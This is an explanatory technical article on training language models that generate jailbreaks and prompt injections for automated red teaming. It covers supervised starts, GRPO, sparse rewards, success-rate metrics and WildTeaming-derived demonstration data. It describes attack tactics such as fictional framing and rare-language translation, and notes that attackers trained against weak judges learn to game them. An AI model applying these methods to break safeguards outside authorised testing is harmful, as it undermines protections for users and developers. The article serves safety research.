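# Supervised starts for automated red-teaming attackers and their effect on later exploration

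## How attack-generating models are trained and judged

Automated red teaming uses one language model to search for prompts that make another misbehave. Chatbot developers train their systems to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with fraud, and a prompt that gets around this training is called a jailbreak. Finding jailbreaks by hand is slow, so since early attempts by Perez and colleagues in 2022, researchers have also trained models to search for them. Many of these training methods use a supervised start, in which the model imitates known jailbreaks before exploring through reinforcement learning.

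The search runs in a loop with four parts. A goal describes some forbidden behaviour. The attacker, the model in training, reads the goal and writes a prompt. The target, the model under test, answers the prompt. The judge, a classifier or another language model, decides whether the answer counts as a successful attack. In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) write the goal as $x$, the attacker's prompt as $y \sim \pi_{adv}(\cdot \mid x)$ and the target's answer as $z \sim \pi_{tgt}(\cdot \mid y)$, where $\sim$ means "sampled from". The attacker's and target's outputs both involve chance, so the same goal can end in a success on one pass and a refusal on the next.

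*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the judge from an "oracle" standard of success, such as an expert's ruling on whether an answer breaks company policy. Developers want the oracle's ruling, but training requires verdicts on many thousands of answers, so they use the judge as a stand-in.

Guo and colleagues train their attacker for variety as well as success because they want it to expose as many of the target's faults as possible. Variety also matters in practice because successful attacks often become training data for the target. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran attacker and target through such a cycle. Each successful attack yielded a pair of answers, the harmful one and a short refusal, and the target learned to favour the refusal. If the attacker repeats itself, the target learns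 from a narrow range of failures, so it may well refuse many rewordings of one attack and still fail against a different one.

### Imitation and reinforcement

A language model assigns a probability to every text it could write, building it up token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that an attacker with adjustable weights $\theta$ writes attack $y$ when given goal $x$. Supervised fine-tuning takes a set $D$ of demonstrations, each pairing a goal with an example attack, and adjusts the weights to make those examples more probable:

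$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Neither the target nor the judge appears in this formula. A demonstration that every current model refuses counts as much in training as one that still works, so any quality control has to happen when the developer chooses the data. If the demonstrations include a written plan before the attack, the attacker learns to write a plan too.

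Reinforcement learning drops the fixed examples. The attacker writes its own attacks, the loop runs, and the training adjusts the weights to raise the expected reward $R$, which in the simplest case is 1 when the judge reports success and 0 otherwise:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(x,y,z)\big]$$

The two methods update the attacker in similar ways. The gradient of the second objective, meaning the direction in which training moves the weights, is the average of $R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over sampled attacks. This is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning, except that the attacker writes the examples and each one is weighted by its score $R$. Training therefore cannot directly reinforce an attack that the attacker never samples. This is the main reason for interest in supervised starts, since imitation changes what the attacker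 is likely to sample when exploration begins.

### Group relative policy optimization

Raw rewards are a poor way to weight training updates because they don't account for the difficulty of each goal. Nearly any attack succeeds on some goals, while one success in fifty is remarkable on others. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method, handles this by training a second large network, the value model, to predict the attacker's expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an alternative that needs less memory and that several attacker recipes have since adopted. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO removes one of the three sets of model weights that PPO needs.

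GRPO samples a group of $G$ attacks for the same goal, sends each to the target, and collects the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each attack then receives an advantage, which measures how far it did better or worse than its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes attacks with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. In a group of 16, the size used in Tava's experiment, rewards of 0 and 1 give the following advantages.

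| Successes in the group | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | none present |

A group of attacks produces a learning signal only if it is informative, meaning that its rewards differ. The attacker learns nothing if every attack in the group fails or every attack succeeds. When only one attack in a hard group succeeds, training strongly reinforces that attack. In Tava's runs, which had no supervised start, 39% of groups were informative early in training and 89% towards the end.

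Some researchers have proposed not dividing by the standard deviation because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, the division gives extra weight to questions whose answers get similar scores. But without the division, questions with a few correct answers among many wrong ones count for less, and those may be the ones most worth learning from. For attackers, such questions are the goals that the target defends best.

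Another reason Guo and colleagues give for preferring GRPO to PPO in red teaming is that variety is a property of whole attacks, whereas PPO estimates an advantage for each token. GRPO also samples a group of attacks on the same goal, so variety can conveniently be measured by comparing each attack with the others in its group.

The full objective adds two brakes:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\Vert\, \pi_{ref})\Big)\right]$$

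Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attack $i$ under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio far from 1 based on one batch of samples. Tava's runs use $\varepsilon = 0.2$, so making a successful attack more likely no longer improves the objective once its ratio passes 1.2.

The KL penalty also discourages the attacker from moving far from a reference policy $\pi_{ref}$, a frozen copy of an earlier model. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. GRPO estimates this divergence as $\pi_{ref}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{ref}/\pi_\theta) - 1$, which is zero where the two models agree and positive everywhere else. When the attacker gives a token twice the reference's probability, the estimate is about 0.19; at ten times the probability,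 it is about 1.4. *DeepSeekMath* includes the penalty in the training loss instead of the reward, which keeps the advantage calculation simple.

The strength of this penalty depends on $\beta$ and the choice of reference, both of which vary considerably in practice. Tava set $\beta$ to 0.005 and used the untrained base model as the reference. Guo and colleagues used 0.01 in an early phase of reinforcement learning and 0.04 later. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of how it trained a reasoning model, describes periodically replacing the reference with the latest policy so that the model could move far from its starting point over thousands of training steps. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, omits the penalty. The choice of reference matters particularly after a supervised start, because freezing the fine-tuned attacker as the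 reference penalises every departure from the imitated jailbreaks, including departures towards better ones.

### Counting successes

The usual score for an attacker is its attack success rate, or ASR. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on attacks that unfold over several turns of conversation, defines the two common versions. ASR@1 allows one attempt per goal and reports the share of goals on which it succeeds. ASR@k allows $k$ attempts and counts a goal as broken if any of them succeeds:

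$$\mathrm{ASR@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of } k \text{ attempts on goal } i \text{ succeeds}\big]$$

ASR@1 and ASR@k can differ greatly. If each attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of $p = 0.01$, where a single attempt succeeds 1% of the time and 90 attempts produce at least one success about 60% of the time, with no improvement in the attack. ASR@k can also hide differences between attackers when their scores reach the maximum. Tava's three trained attackers reached ASR@1 of 0.73, 0.58 and 0.81 on 26 development goals, but all three scored 1.00 on ASR@8.

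When $k$ is large, some of the attacker's measured success can also come from the target's own randomness. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, 100 times each, with no jailbreak. The ASR was 100% under a keyword judge, which reports success whenever an answer contains none of a list of refusal phrases, and 50% under a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were.

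Judges disagree even more about real attacks. In the same study, the keyword judge counted 96.0% of attacks that translate the request into a rarely used language as successful, while the language model counted 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues point out that disagreement alone doesn't establish which judge is wrong, but they also examined the answers. For one of the three targets, 31 of the 50 selected answers only translated the request back into English. Counting such answers as successes does more damage in training than in a results table, because reinforcement learning turns the judge's verdict into the reward. An attacker trained against a keyword judge therefore has an incentive to elicit harmless answers.

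*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses $k$ differently, for the number of times a prompt is evaluated to test whether it succeeds consistently. A larger $k$ makes this test stricter and lowers the reported rate, because prompts that passed once by luck drop out. Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing ASRs with mismatched definitions to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another. Such a comparison is worthless even if both numbers are accurate. Useful comparisons of attackers with and without a supervised start therefore hold the goals, targets, judge and number of attempts fixed, which mostly happens within a single paper.

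### Measuring variety

Researchers usually measure attack diversity by wording or by meaning. For wording, they use self-BLEU, which is based on a machine translation metric called BLEU. BLEU scores how many of a text's word sequences also occur in a set of reference texts. Self-BLEU uses the attacker's other attacks as the references, so a high score means the attacks repeat each other's wording. Guo and colleagues average it over sequences of one to five words.

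For meaning, an encoder network turns each attack into a list of numbers, its embedding $\phi(y)$, in such a way that texts with similar content tend to lie in similar directions. The mean distance between all pairs among $m$ attacks is then

$$\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi(y_i),\phi(y_j)\big)\Big)$$

Tava computes this for each goal, adds the results, and divides the sum by the untrained attacker's sum. A value of 1 means training has preserved the original spread, and 0.75 means training has removed a quarter of it.

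Neither self-BLEU nor embedding distance measures how many different ideas a set of attacks contains. Suppose a chatbot has been told not to reveal the ending of a novel. One attack asks for a short story in which a librarian tells her friend how the book ends. Another requests a stage scene where a bookseller explains the final chapter to customers. The two share no vocabulary apart from small words, so self-BLEU would rate them as nearly unrelated. Embedding distance would probably place them closer together, though perhaps not close enough to count as duplicates. Yet both attacks hide the request inside a piece of fiction, and a chatbot that has learned to recognize that tactic should resist both.

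The same gap appears in real data. Tava counts two attacks on one goal as near-duplicates when the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds 0.95, but acknowledges that paraphrases of a single template can fall below that threshold. In one of the runs, the near-duplicate rate was 21% at the last checkpoint, while 79% of the successful attacks used hypothetical or fictional framing. The contrast is only suggestive, because the two figures come from different pools of attacks and the family labels were assigned automatically. Length also affects measured variety. Before any training, Tava's shortest pairs of attacks were 0.24 to 0.26 apart on average and the longest about 0.20, so an attacker can appear to lose variety simply by writing longer attacks.

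An attacker model can also achieve high diversity by writing nonsense. Guo and colleagues therefore give their diversity reward only when a classifier finds that the attack still pursues its goal, and Tava excludes messages that are very short, very long or open with a refusal.

### Two meanings of "cold start"

Papers on attackers use "cold start" to mean either the supervised start, which is a stage of training, or the zero-reward problem. In the zero-reward problem, every attack early in reinforcement learning fails, so every advantage is zero and the attacker has nothing to learn from. The shared name is especially confusing because the supervised start is a common remedy for the zero-reward problem.

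The recipe and much of its vocabulary go back to *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), which uses "cold start" in two senses. One passage describes supervised fine-tuning "as a cold start", while another says the fine-tuning is meant to prevent "the early unstable cold start phase" of reinforcement learning. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) repeats both senses in a single bullet point. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reverses the usual sense, applying "cold-start approach" to the variant that skips supervised fine-tuning.

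DeepSeek trained that variant, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying GRPO directly to a base model, using simple rules to check whether its answers were correct and in the right format. Its average first-attempt score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, but its reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on thousands of long worked solutions, then ran reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. It used the resulting model to help build a larger set of examples, retrained the base model on them, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition. The two models' training differed in several stages, so the gap of nearly nine points doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised start.

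DeepSeek's reasons for the supervised stage apply only partly to attackers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was already solving about one problem in six when training began, so reward was not scarce. The supervised stage mainly made the output more readable, and DeepSeek describes the motivation in an appendix as "primarily product-driven". Attackers can start with much lower success rates. The first attempts of Tava's three untrained attackers succeeded on 4%, 0% and 0% of the development goals. Guo and colleagues, who also trained a Jailbreak-R1-Zero without the supervised stage, justify the stage on the grounds that their base model lacked knowledge about jailbreaks.

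### The usual order of stages

A typical recipe with a supervised start runs as follows.

1. The developer assembles a set of goals and a set of demonstrations, often by filtering a public collection of jailbreaks and having a model add a written plan to each.
2. Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations produces the starting attacker.
3. Reinforcement learning, frequently GRPO, lets that attacker explore against a target and a judge. Some recipes divide this stage, as Guo and colleagues do when they reward variety and faithfulness to the goal before they reward successful jailbreaks.
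4. The developer measures ASR and diversity on a benchmark, often against targets that played no part in the training.
5. Successful attacks go into the safety training of the target, and the developer may then run the loop again against the hardened model.

Tava's experiment departs from this order by omitting the supervised start and combining the last step with the third. Each round updates the attacker twice and then the target once.

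## Why reinforcement learning stalls when early attacks all fail

A GRPO group in which every attack fails gives the attacker no learning signal. Such groups can slow training a little or stop it altogether, depending on how often they occur. Their frequency depends on the chance that one attack succeeds and the number of attacks in a group.

### The share of informative groups

Let $s$ be the probability that a single attack on a given goal succeeds, and let $K$ be the group size (written $G$ in the GRPO formula above). The attacker samples its attacks independently, so all $K$ fail with probability $(1-s)^K$ and all $K$ succeed with probability $s^K$. In every other case the rewards differ and the group is informative. Because goals vary in difficulty, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, average over the goals $x$ in the training set:

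$$\Lambda_K = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1-(1-s(x))^K - s(x)^K\,\big]$$

Guo and colleagues trained with groups of 6 and Tava with groups of 16. If every goal were equally hard, those sizes would give the following shares.

| Chance that one attack succeeds | Informative groups, $K=6$ | Informative groups, $K=16$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 14.9% |
| 5% | 26.5% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 73.8% | 97.2% |
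| 50% | 96.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 46.9% | 81.5% |

At very low success rates, the share of informative groups is roughly $Ks$, so an attacker that succeeds a tenth as often gets about a tenth of the signal. Larger groups help less than the table suggests because each one uses more queries. Tava's attacker wrote 1,536 attacks before each update. At a success rate of 1%, about 15 of those attacks would succeed, giving about 15 informative groups of 6 or about 14 informative groups of 16.

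Uneven difficulty lowers the share of informative groups further. A goal on which half of all attacks succeed gives an informative group almost every time, so making it easier adds nothing, while a goal on which every attack fails gives none. Easy goals therefore can't make up for hard ones. The expression inside the average is concave in $s$, so its average over varied goals is lower than its value at the average $s$.

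Tava's figures fit this pattern. Early in training, about 4.2% of attacks succeeded. If all goals were equally hard, that rate would make 50% of groups informative, but only 39% were. Late in training, the success rate was about 40%, which under the same assumption would make practically every group informative, but 89% were. The early figures would result if, for example, 46% of goals were impossible and 7.8% of attacks on the rest succeeded, though many other mixtures would also fit. Differences between the three runs also contribute to the gap, and the late figure probably includes some groups in which every attack succeeded.

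Tava also skipped any update in which fewer than 64 attacks carried a signal, which is equivalent to four informative groups out of 96. If all goals were equally hard, the attacker would fall to this threshold at a success rate of roughly 0.27%. None of the three runs fell to the threshold.

### What a stall looks like

The formula gives the amount of signal but not how much an attacker needs. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested this outside red teaming in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train four language models to produce one exact film quote, rewarding only the complete quote. They trained each model twice, once from its unmodified form and once after a supervised stage in which the quote made up a fifth of the examples. The table shows how often each model produced the quote before and after reinforcement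 learning.

| Model | Unmodified: before → after | With imitation: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 0% | 42.8% → 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% → 99.9% | 28.75% → 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% → 10.0% | 14.04% → 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% → 0.71% | 7.96% → 92.5% |

Imitation made training work for the three models that would otherwise have learned little or nothing. Qwen2-7B reached the same final result without it, starting from 3.52% and showing no visible progress for about 40 training steps. A flat reward curve early on is therefore weak evidence that a run has failed.

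The experiment overstates the benefit of imitation because the supervised stage taught the exact sentence that the attacker was later rewarded for producing. In practice, a collection of old jailbreaks may contain nothing that works on a new target.

The table also does not establish a universal threshold. In the same paper, a model that initially solved a competition mathematics problem 3.92% of the time improved only to 10.2% under an all-or-nothing reward, even though it started slightly higher than Qwen2-7B did on the quote.

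A stalled attacker can also start producing less varied attacks. *PISmith* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page. When it compared training methods against a well-defended model, standard GRPO's mean reward stayed near zero and the attacker's outputs lost their randomness, which ended exploration. This probably happened because a few lucky successes received very large advantages and crowded out other attacks, since GRPO would have had nothing to reinforce if every attack had failed.

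### Remedies that still need a success

*PISmith* adds two mechanisms to GRPO: a bonus for randomness that grows as the reward falls, and extra weight for successful attacks when they are rare. Both help when some attacks succeed. On one prompt injection benchmark, Yin and colleagues report an ASR@1 of 95% for this method and 11% for ordinary GRPO. But when they used it to train an attacker directly against two of OpenAI's stronger models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, the ASR stayed at 0%. The extra weight had no effect because the advantages it multiplied were all zero. The randomness bonus does change the attacker's parameters, but it cannot steer the attacker towards attacks that work.

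Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, found the same barrier in a path-finding puzzle. Their model had to find a route through a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and at the start of training it never succeeded. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed, and so did three methods designed for scarce rewards, including one that encourages varied answers. All four worked on a smaller graph, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%.

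The other two methods give credit for individual steps of a solution. They estimate a step's value by having a model complete the solution from that point several times and counting the correct completions. If no completion is ever correct, every step gets a value of zero. Prakash and Buvanesh then used helper models that could already solve the puzzle 65% or 85% of the time. The helpers gave differing step values in about half the cases or more, but the model being trained often collapsed into repeating characters or words. Mixing in puzzles of intermediate difficulty did work. The researchers deliberately left supervised fine-tuning out of the comparison, so their results don't show how it would have performed.

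Clay and colleagues got better results with partial credit. When they rewarded closeness to the film quote, the model that had started at 0.48% reached nearly 50%. Credit for intermediate steps raised the success rate on the mathematics problem from 3.92% to 92.2%. The two papers are compatible because Clay and colleagues' partial credit measured progress directly, without requiring any attempt to succeed. An equivalent for red teaming would be a score that ranks two refused attacks by how close each came to working. A judge that only reports success or failure can't provide that score, and it isn't clear that a refusal contains enough information for any judge to do so.

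### Four causes of zero reward

An attack earns a reward only if the attacker writes it instead of refusing, the training program can find it in the output, it pursues the assigned goal, and the target gives in. If each probability is conditional on the steps before it, the success rate is their product:

$$s = p_{\text{comply}} \times p_{\text{parse}} \times p_{\text{on goal}} \times p_{\text{target yields}}$$

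If these are 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05, then $s$ is 1%, and about 6% of groups of six are informative. If imitation raises each of the first three to 0.95 and leaves the target's resistance unchanged, $s$ rises to 4.3% and the informative share to 23%. The attacker then has roughly four times as many informative groups to learn from, even though its tactics are no better. But if the target yields to only one well-made attack in ten thousand, the same improvement achieves almost nothing, because $s$ can never exceed the last factor.

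**The attacker refuses its task.** Developers usually build attackers from safety-trained chat models, which can refuse to write a jailbreak. The refusal then goes to the target in place of an attack, the target gives a harmless reply, and the judge records a failure. The untrained attacker in SEMA, a method for attacks over several turns, had this problem. Imitation should work well against it because every demonstration shows the attacker complying, but it may not always be necessary. Tava's instructions to the attacker described an authorized safety evaluation, and at most 2.9% of attacks from the trained checkpoints were refusals or of unsuitable length.

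**The program can't parse the output.** Guo and colleagues ask the attacker to put its plan inside one pair of markers and the attack inside another. If the attacker omits the second pair, the program may have nothing to send to the target, even if the idea is good. This is the easiest fault to fix by imitation, because every demonstration uses the same format while the goals and tactics change. For simpler formats, an example in the instructions may be enough, and Yin and colleagues use this approach.

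**The attack drifts from its goal.** An attacker can write a prompt that the target answers because it no longer asks for anything forbidden. Guo and colleagues attribute this drift to the base model's lack of training on jailbreak instructions. Demonstrations that pair goals with faithful attacks should help, but Guo and colleagues evidently didn't consider them sufficient, since their next stage also rewards attacks for staying on goal. That stage reduced the number of attempts needed for a success without raising the ASR much. They attribute this to more faithful attacks.

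**The target resists.** Here the attack is complete, readable and on goal, but the target still refuses. Imitation helps if the demonstrations contain tactics that at least occasionally work on this target. If the target's developer has already trained it against the same public jailbreaks, the attacker may learn to produce fluent attacks that all fail. Guo and colleagues saw a similar problem when they took an attacker that had been through both the supervised start and the on-goal stage and trained it against an ordinary, unweakened target. The reward stayed sparse and did not rise steadily.

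Before choosing a remedy, a developer can find the main cause of failure by sampling a few hundred attacks and counting the refusals, the unreadable outputs and the attacks that miss the goal. If most failures are on-goal attacks that the target refused, more demonstrations of the same kind are unlikely to help.

### Testing the reasons for a supervised start

Guo and colleagues name three difficulties in applying reinforcement learning to jailbreaks: the base model lacks jailbreak knowledge, training gets trapped in local optima where the attacker repeats nearly the same successful attack, and rewards are sparse. The supervised start is meant to supply the missing knowledge. To avoid local optima, they mainly reward variety within each group, though they later credit the supervised start with helping too. To address sparse rewards, they mainly use a set of deliberately weakened targets.

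Missing knowledge best fits the arithmetic, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen a tactic that the attacker never tries. But a model may know a tactic and seldom use it, and training requires only occasional use. Guo and colleagues' Jailbreak-R1-Zero, which had no supervised start, finished about nine percentage points behind the full version in average ASR. That gap matters, but it doesn't look like the result of an attacker that lacked the knowledge to begin. Jailbreak-R1-Zero did have help from the on-goal stage and the weakened targets, so the comparison can't show how it would have done against full-strength targets from the start.

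Sparse reward and a lack of useful tactics are largely the same problem, since an attacker without such tactics rarely succeeds. A supervised start can make rewards less sparse by raising any of the four factors in the product. But in the failed run against the unweakened target, rewards were still too sparse even though the attacker had already had its supervised start. Training against three weakened versions of the target, in order of increasing resistance, provided the steady signal. For this recipe, the weakened targets seem to have done more than the demonstrations to solve the sparse-reward problem.

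The local-optima argument applies later in training, because an attacker has to succeed before it can fixate on a success. A lone success in a group gets a large advantage, so training then pushes hard towards whatever happened to work first. A supervised start would help if it gave the attacker several different ways to succeed early on. It could do harm if one family of jailbreaks dominated the demonstrations and supplied most of the early successes. The zero-reward argument does not show which of these will happen.

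### Low initial success is weak evidence

Tava's three attackers all learned to attack the target effectively, despite starting with an ASR@1 of 0% to 4%. They had no supervised start, and their instructions contained no example attacks or descriptions of strategies.

Those starting scores understate the attackers' ability because ASR@1 counted only one attempt on each of 26 goals. When Tava allowed eight attempts per goal, the same untrained attackers succeeded on between 15% and 23% of the goals. Across the three runs, they succeeded in 20 of 624 attempts (3.2%), which is enough to make many groups of 16 informative.

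These runs had no comparison group with a supervised start, so they don't show whether demonstrations would have made training faster. The target was Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, so it's also unclear whether the attackers would have coped with a stronger one. Yin and colleagues train their attacker on a sequence of increasingly robust targets. They found that an ASR@1 of 1.9% on the next target before training was enough for the attacker to learn from it. Another of their attackers, which had failed in all 1,800 attempts on that target before training, improved very little.

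The number of attempts matters a great deal when a developer uses such a test to decide whether a supervised start is necessary. If goals are equally hard, the true success rate after zero successes in 26 attempts could still be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 84% of groups of 16 would be informative. Zero successes in 1,800 attempts lowers the upper limit to about 0.17%, and fewer than 3% of groups would be informative at that rate.

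## From collected jailbreaks to a fine-tuned attacker

A developer who wants a supervised start must choose which jailbreaks the attacker will imitate and in what form. For Jailbreak-R1, Guo and colleagues took jailbreaks from WildTeaming, a project that gathered tactics from chatbot users, and cut them down to 2,000 varied examples. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a general-purpose chat model, use each example to write a plan and a new attack. They then fine-tuned the same model on its own plans and attacks to produce the starting attacker.

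### Where the jailbreaks come from

In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues looked for jailbreaks in two public collections of chatbot conversations. One of them, *WildChat* (2024), contains conversations with ChatGPT, and at least one of two classifiers rated about a tenth of its user messages toxic. Jiang and colleagues took single-turn conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the answer. They sent each prompt to Tulu2-7B, a model with light safety training, and kept the prompts that drew a harmful answer, about 16,850 in all.

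The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then labelled known tactics and proposed new ones across the whole set, finding 105,438 instances. Grouping instances with similar definitions left 5,688 distinct tactics. The same procedure found 510 in a well-known set of 666 jailbreak templates. The user logs supplied about 11 times as many tactics, but they also contained 25 times as many prompts, which explains much of their greater variety.

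To build a dataset for safety training, Jiang and colleagues then had GPT-4 write 50,050 plain harmful requests. GPT-4 and Mixtral-8×7B disguised these requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics each. Two classifiers removed attacks that had drifted off topic or become harmless, leaving 82,728. Guo and colleagues say only that their jailbreaks come from WildTeaming, but they probably mean this set, since it makes up most of the project's published attacks. If so, language models wrote the jailbreaks using tactics that people had supplied.

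Because of this history, the collection has no attacks that unfold over several turns, and it misses any jailbreak so well disguised that the moderation tool flagged neither the prompt nor the answer. The users' prompts were tested for success only against a weakly defended model. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) points out that WildTeaming combines requests and tactics at random, without using the results of earlier attacks. A tactic that nearly always fails can therefore appear as often as one that works.

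The tactics are also old. When Jiang and colleagues tested their method, it got the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to produce 79.9% of the test behaviours, with several attempts at each. Newer targets may have been trained on the same data, which Jiang and colleagues published for that purpose. When they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions with the refusals removed, attacks held out from their dataset succeeded 71.0% of the time. Adding 200,000 examples from the dataset to the training cut this to 1.7%. An attacker that faithfully imitates this collection would probably have very little success at first against a target trained that way.

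### What the filters select

Guo and colleagues first removed jailbreaks longer than 1,024 tokens to keep the attacker from collapsing into repetitive patterns during training. This also removed tactics that need length, such as elaborate fictional settings. Losing those tactics probably matters little, because they capped the attacker's output at 512 tokens when they tested it.

Next, a classifier removed jailbreaks that had drifted from their original goal. Guo and colleagues built it by having GPT-4 label about 7,000 pairs of goals and attacks, then training a much smaller model on the labels. Their labelling rule requires the goal's main nouns and actions, or close synonyms, to be explicit in the attack's request. This is a sensible way to catch drift, but a small classifier may also reject attacks whose goal is well hidden, because it can't identify the request.

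The last filter used K-means clustering to choose 2,000 varied examples. K-means places a chosen number of centre points among the texts' embeddings and assigns each text to its nearest centre. It then moves each centre to the average of its texts and repeats both steps until the assignments settle. In symbols, it looks for centres $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ that make this sum small:

$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert \phi(y_i) - \mu_j \rVert^2$$

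Drawing examples evenly from the clusters makes rare kinds of jailbreak much more likely to be selected. Suppose 10,000 jailbreaks pass the earlier filters and only three of them use a particular tactic. A random sample of 2,000 would miss all three about half the time. If the three form a cluster of their own, an even draw includes at least one. An attacker fine-tuned without any examples of the tactic may never try it during reinforcement learning.

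However, K-means clustering of whole prompts may separate a jailbreak about fraud from one about weapons even if both use the same tactic, because a prompt's embedding also reflects its subject. Guo and colleagues chose the goals for the new attacks at random, so an attack need not share the subject of the example it was modelled on. Some of the variety that clustering preserves may therefore be lost in the new attacks. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem in their own grouping by embedding the definitions of tactics instead of the prompts.

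The three filters test length, goal and variety, but not whether the jailbreak works. The number of queries needed can't be the reason. Trying each demonstration once would have taken 2,000 queries to the targets, while the last stage of training took about 30,000, with the attacker writing six attacks for each of about 5,000 goals.

Other arguments for not selecting jailbreaks for success are better. A jailbreak that fails against one target may work against another, and selecting for success on a single target would favour tactics that exploit its particular weaknesses. Reinforcement learning will also sort good attacks from bad ones later, although a set full of obsolete jailbreaks could bring back the zero-reward problem. One compromise is to test examples against several targets and keep any that work on at least one, along with a small share of the failures.

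### Rewriting the examples

Guo and colleagues showed each of the 2,000 selected jailbreaks to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as an optional example and asked it to write a plan and an attack for a given goal. They used these responses as demonstrations for fine-tuning, rather than the jailbreaks themselves. In other recipes, a stronger teacher model writes the demonstrations. Guo and colleagues used the model they were about to train, to close the gap between the demonstrations and what it would naturally write.

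A small gap helps because of how fine-tuning works. At each position in a demonstration, training raises the score of the demonstrated token by an amount proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives that token. The increase is therefore about ten times as large for a token with a probability of 0.01 as for one with a probability of 0.9. A jailbreak in an unfamiliar style is full of improbable tokens, many of which have nothing to do with its tactic, so the model changes a great deal just to learn punctuation and phrasing.

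Let $\pi_0$ be the original model and $e$ the example jailbreak. The model writes its demonstration with the example in view, but then learns to produce it from the goal alone:

$$\tilde{y} \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x, e), \qquad \text{then} \quad \max_\theta \; \log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)$$

The tokens that carry the tactic contribute most to the update because they are probable with the example and improbable without it. Ordinary phrasing contributes little because its probability is about the same either way. Ideally, the attacker learns the tactic without changing its style.

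Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this idea on ordinary tasks. They had a Llama 2 chat model rewrite the reference answers in a dataset, then trained it on the rewritten versions. When they trained the model to call software functions, the original answers lowered its score on school mathematics from 29.4% to 21.5%. With rewritten answers the score was 29.1%, and the model was also slightly better at calling functions (36.6% against 34.8%). The model's weights changed less as more rewritten answers were mixed in.

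Later work gives broadly the same explanation. *RL's Razor* (2025) concludes that how much a model forgets depends on how far its output probabilities on the new task move from the original model's. *MixSD* (2026) includes a training method that closely resembles Guo and colleagues' procedure, in which the model writes each training answer while it can see the correct one. The table compares this method with ordinary fine-tuning when each is used to make a model memorise invented facts. The scores are averages over five tests of general ability.

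| Model | Before training | Original answers | Answers in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.5 | 14.3 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.6 | 43.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 46.1 | 66.7 |

Rewriting preserved far more ability in the two larger models but slightly less in the smallest. Guo and colleagues' model has about 7 billion parameters, so the result for the 8-billion-parameter model is probably the closest guide. An attacker doesn't need to be good at mathematics, but it does need to write fluently, follow formatting instructions and understand goals that none of its demonstrations cover. Fine-tuning can damage these general abilities.

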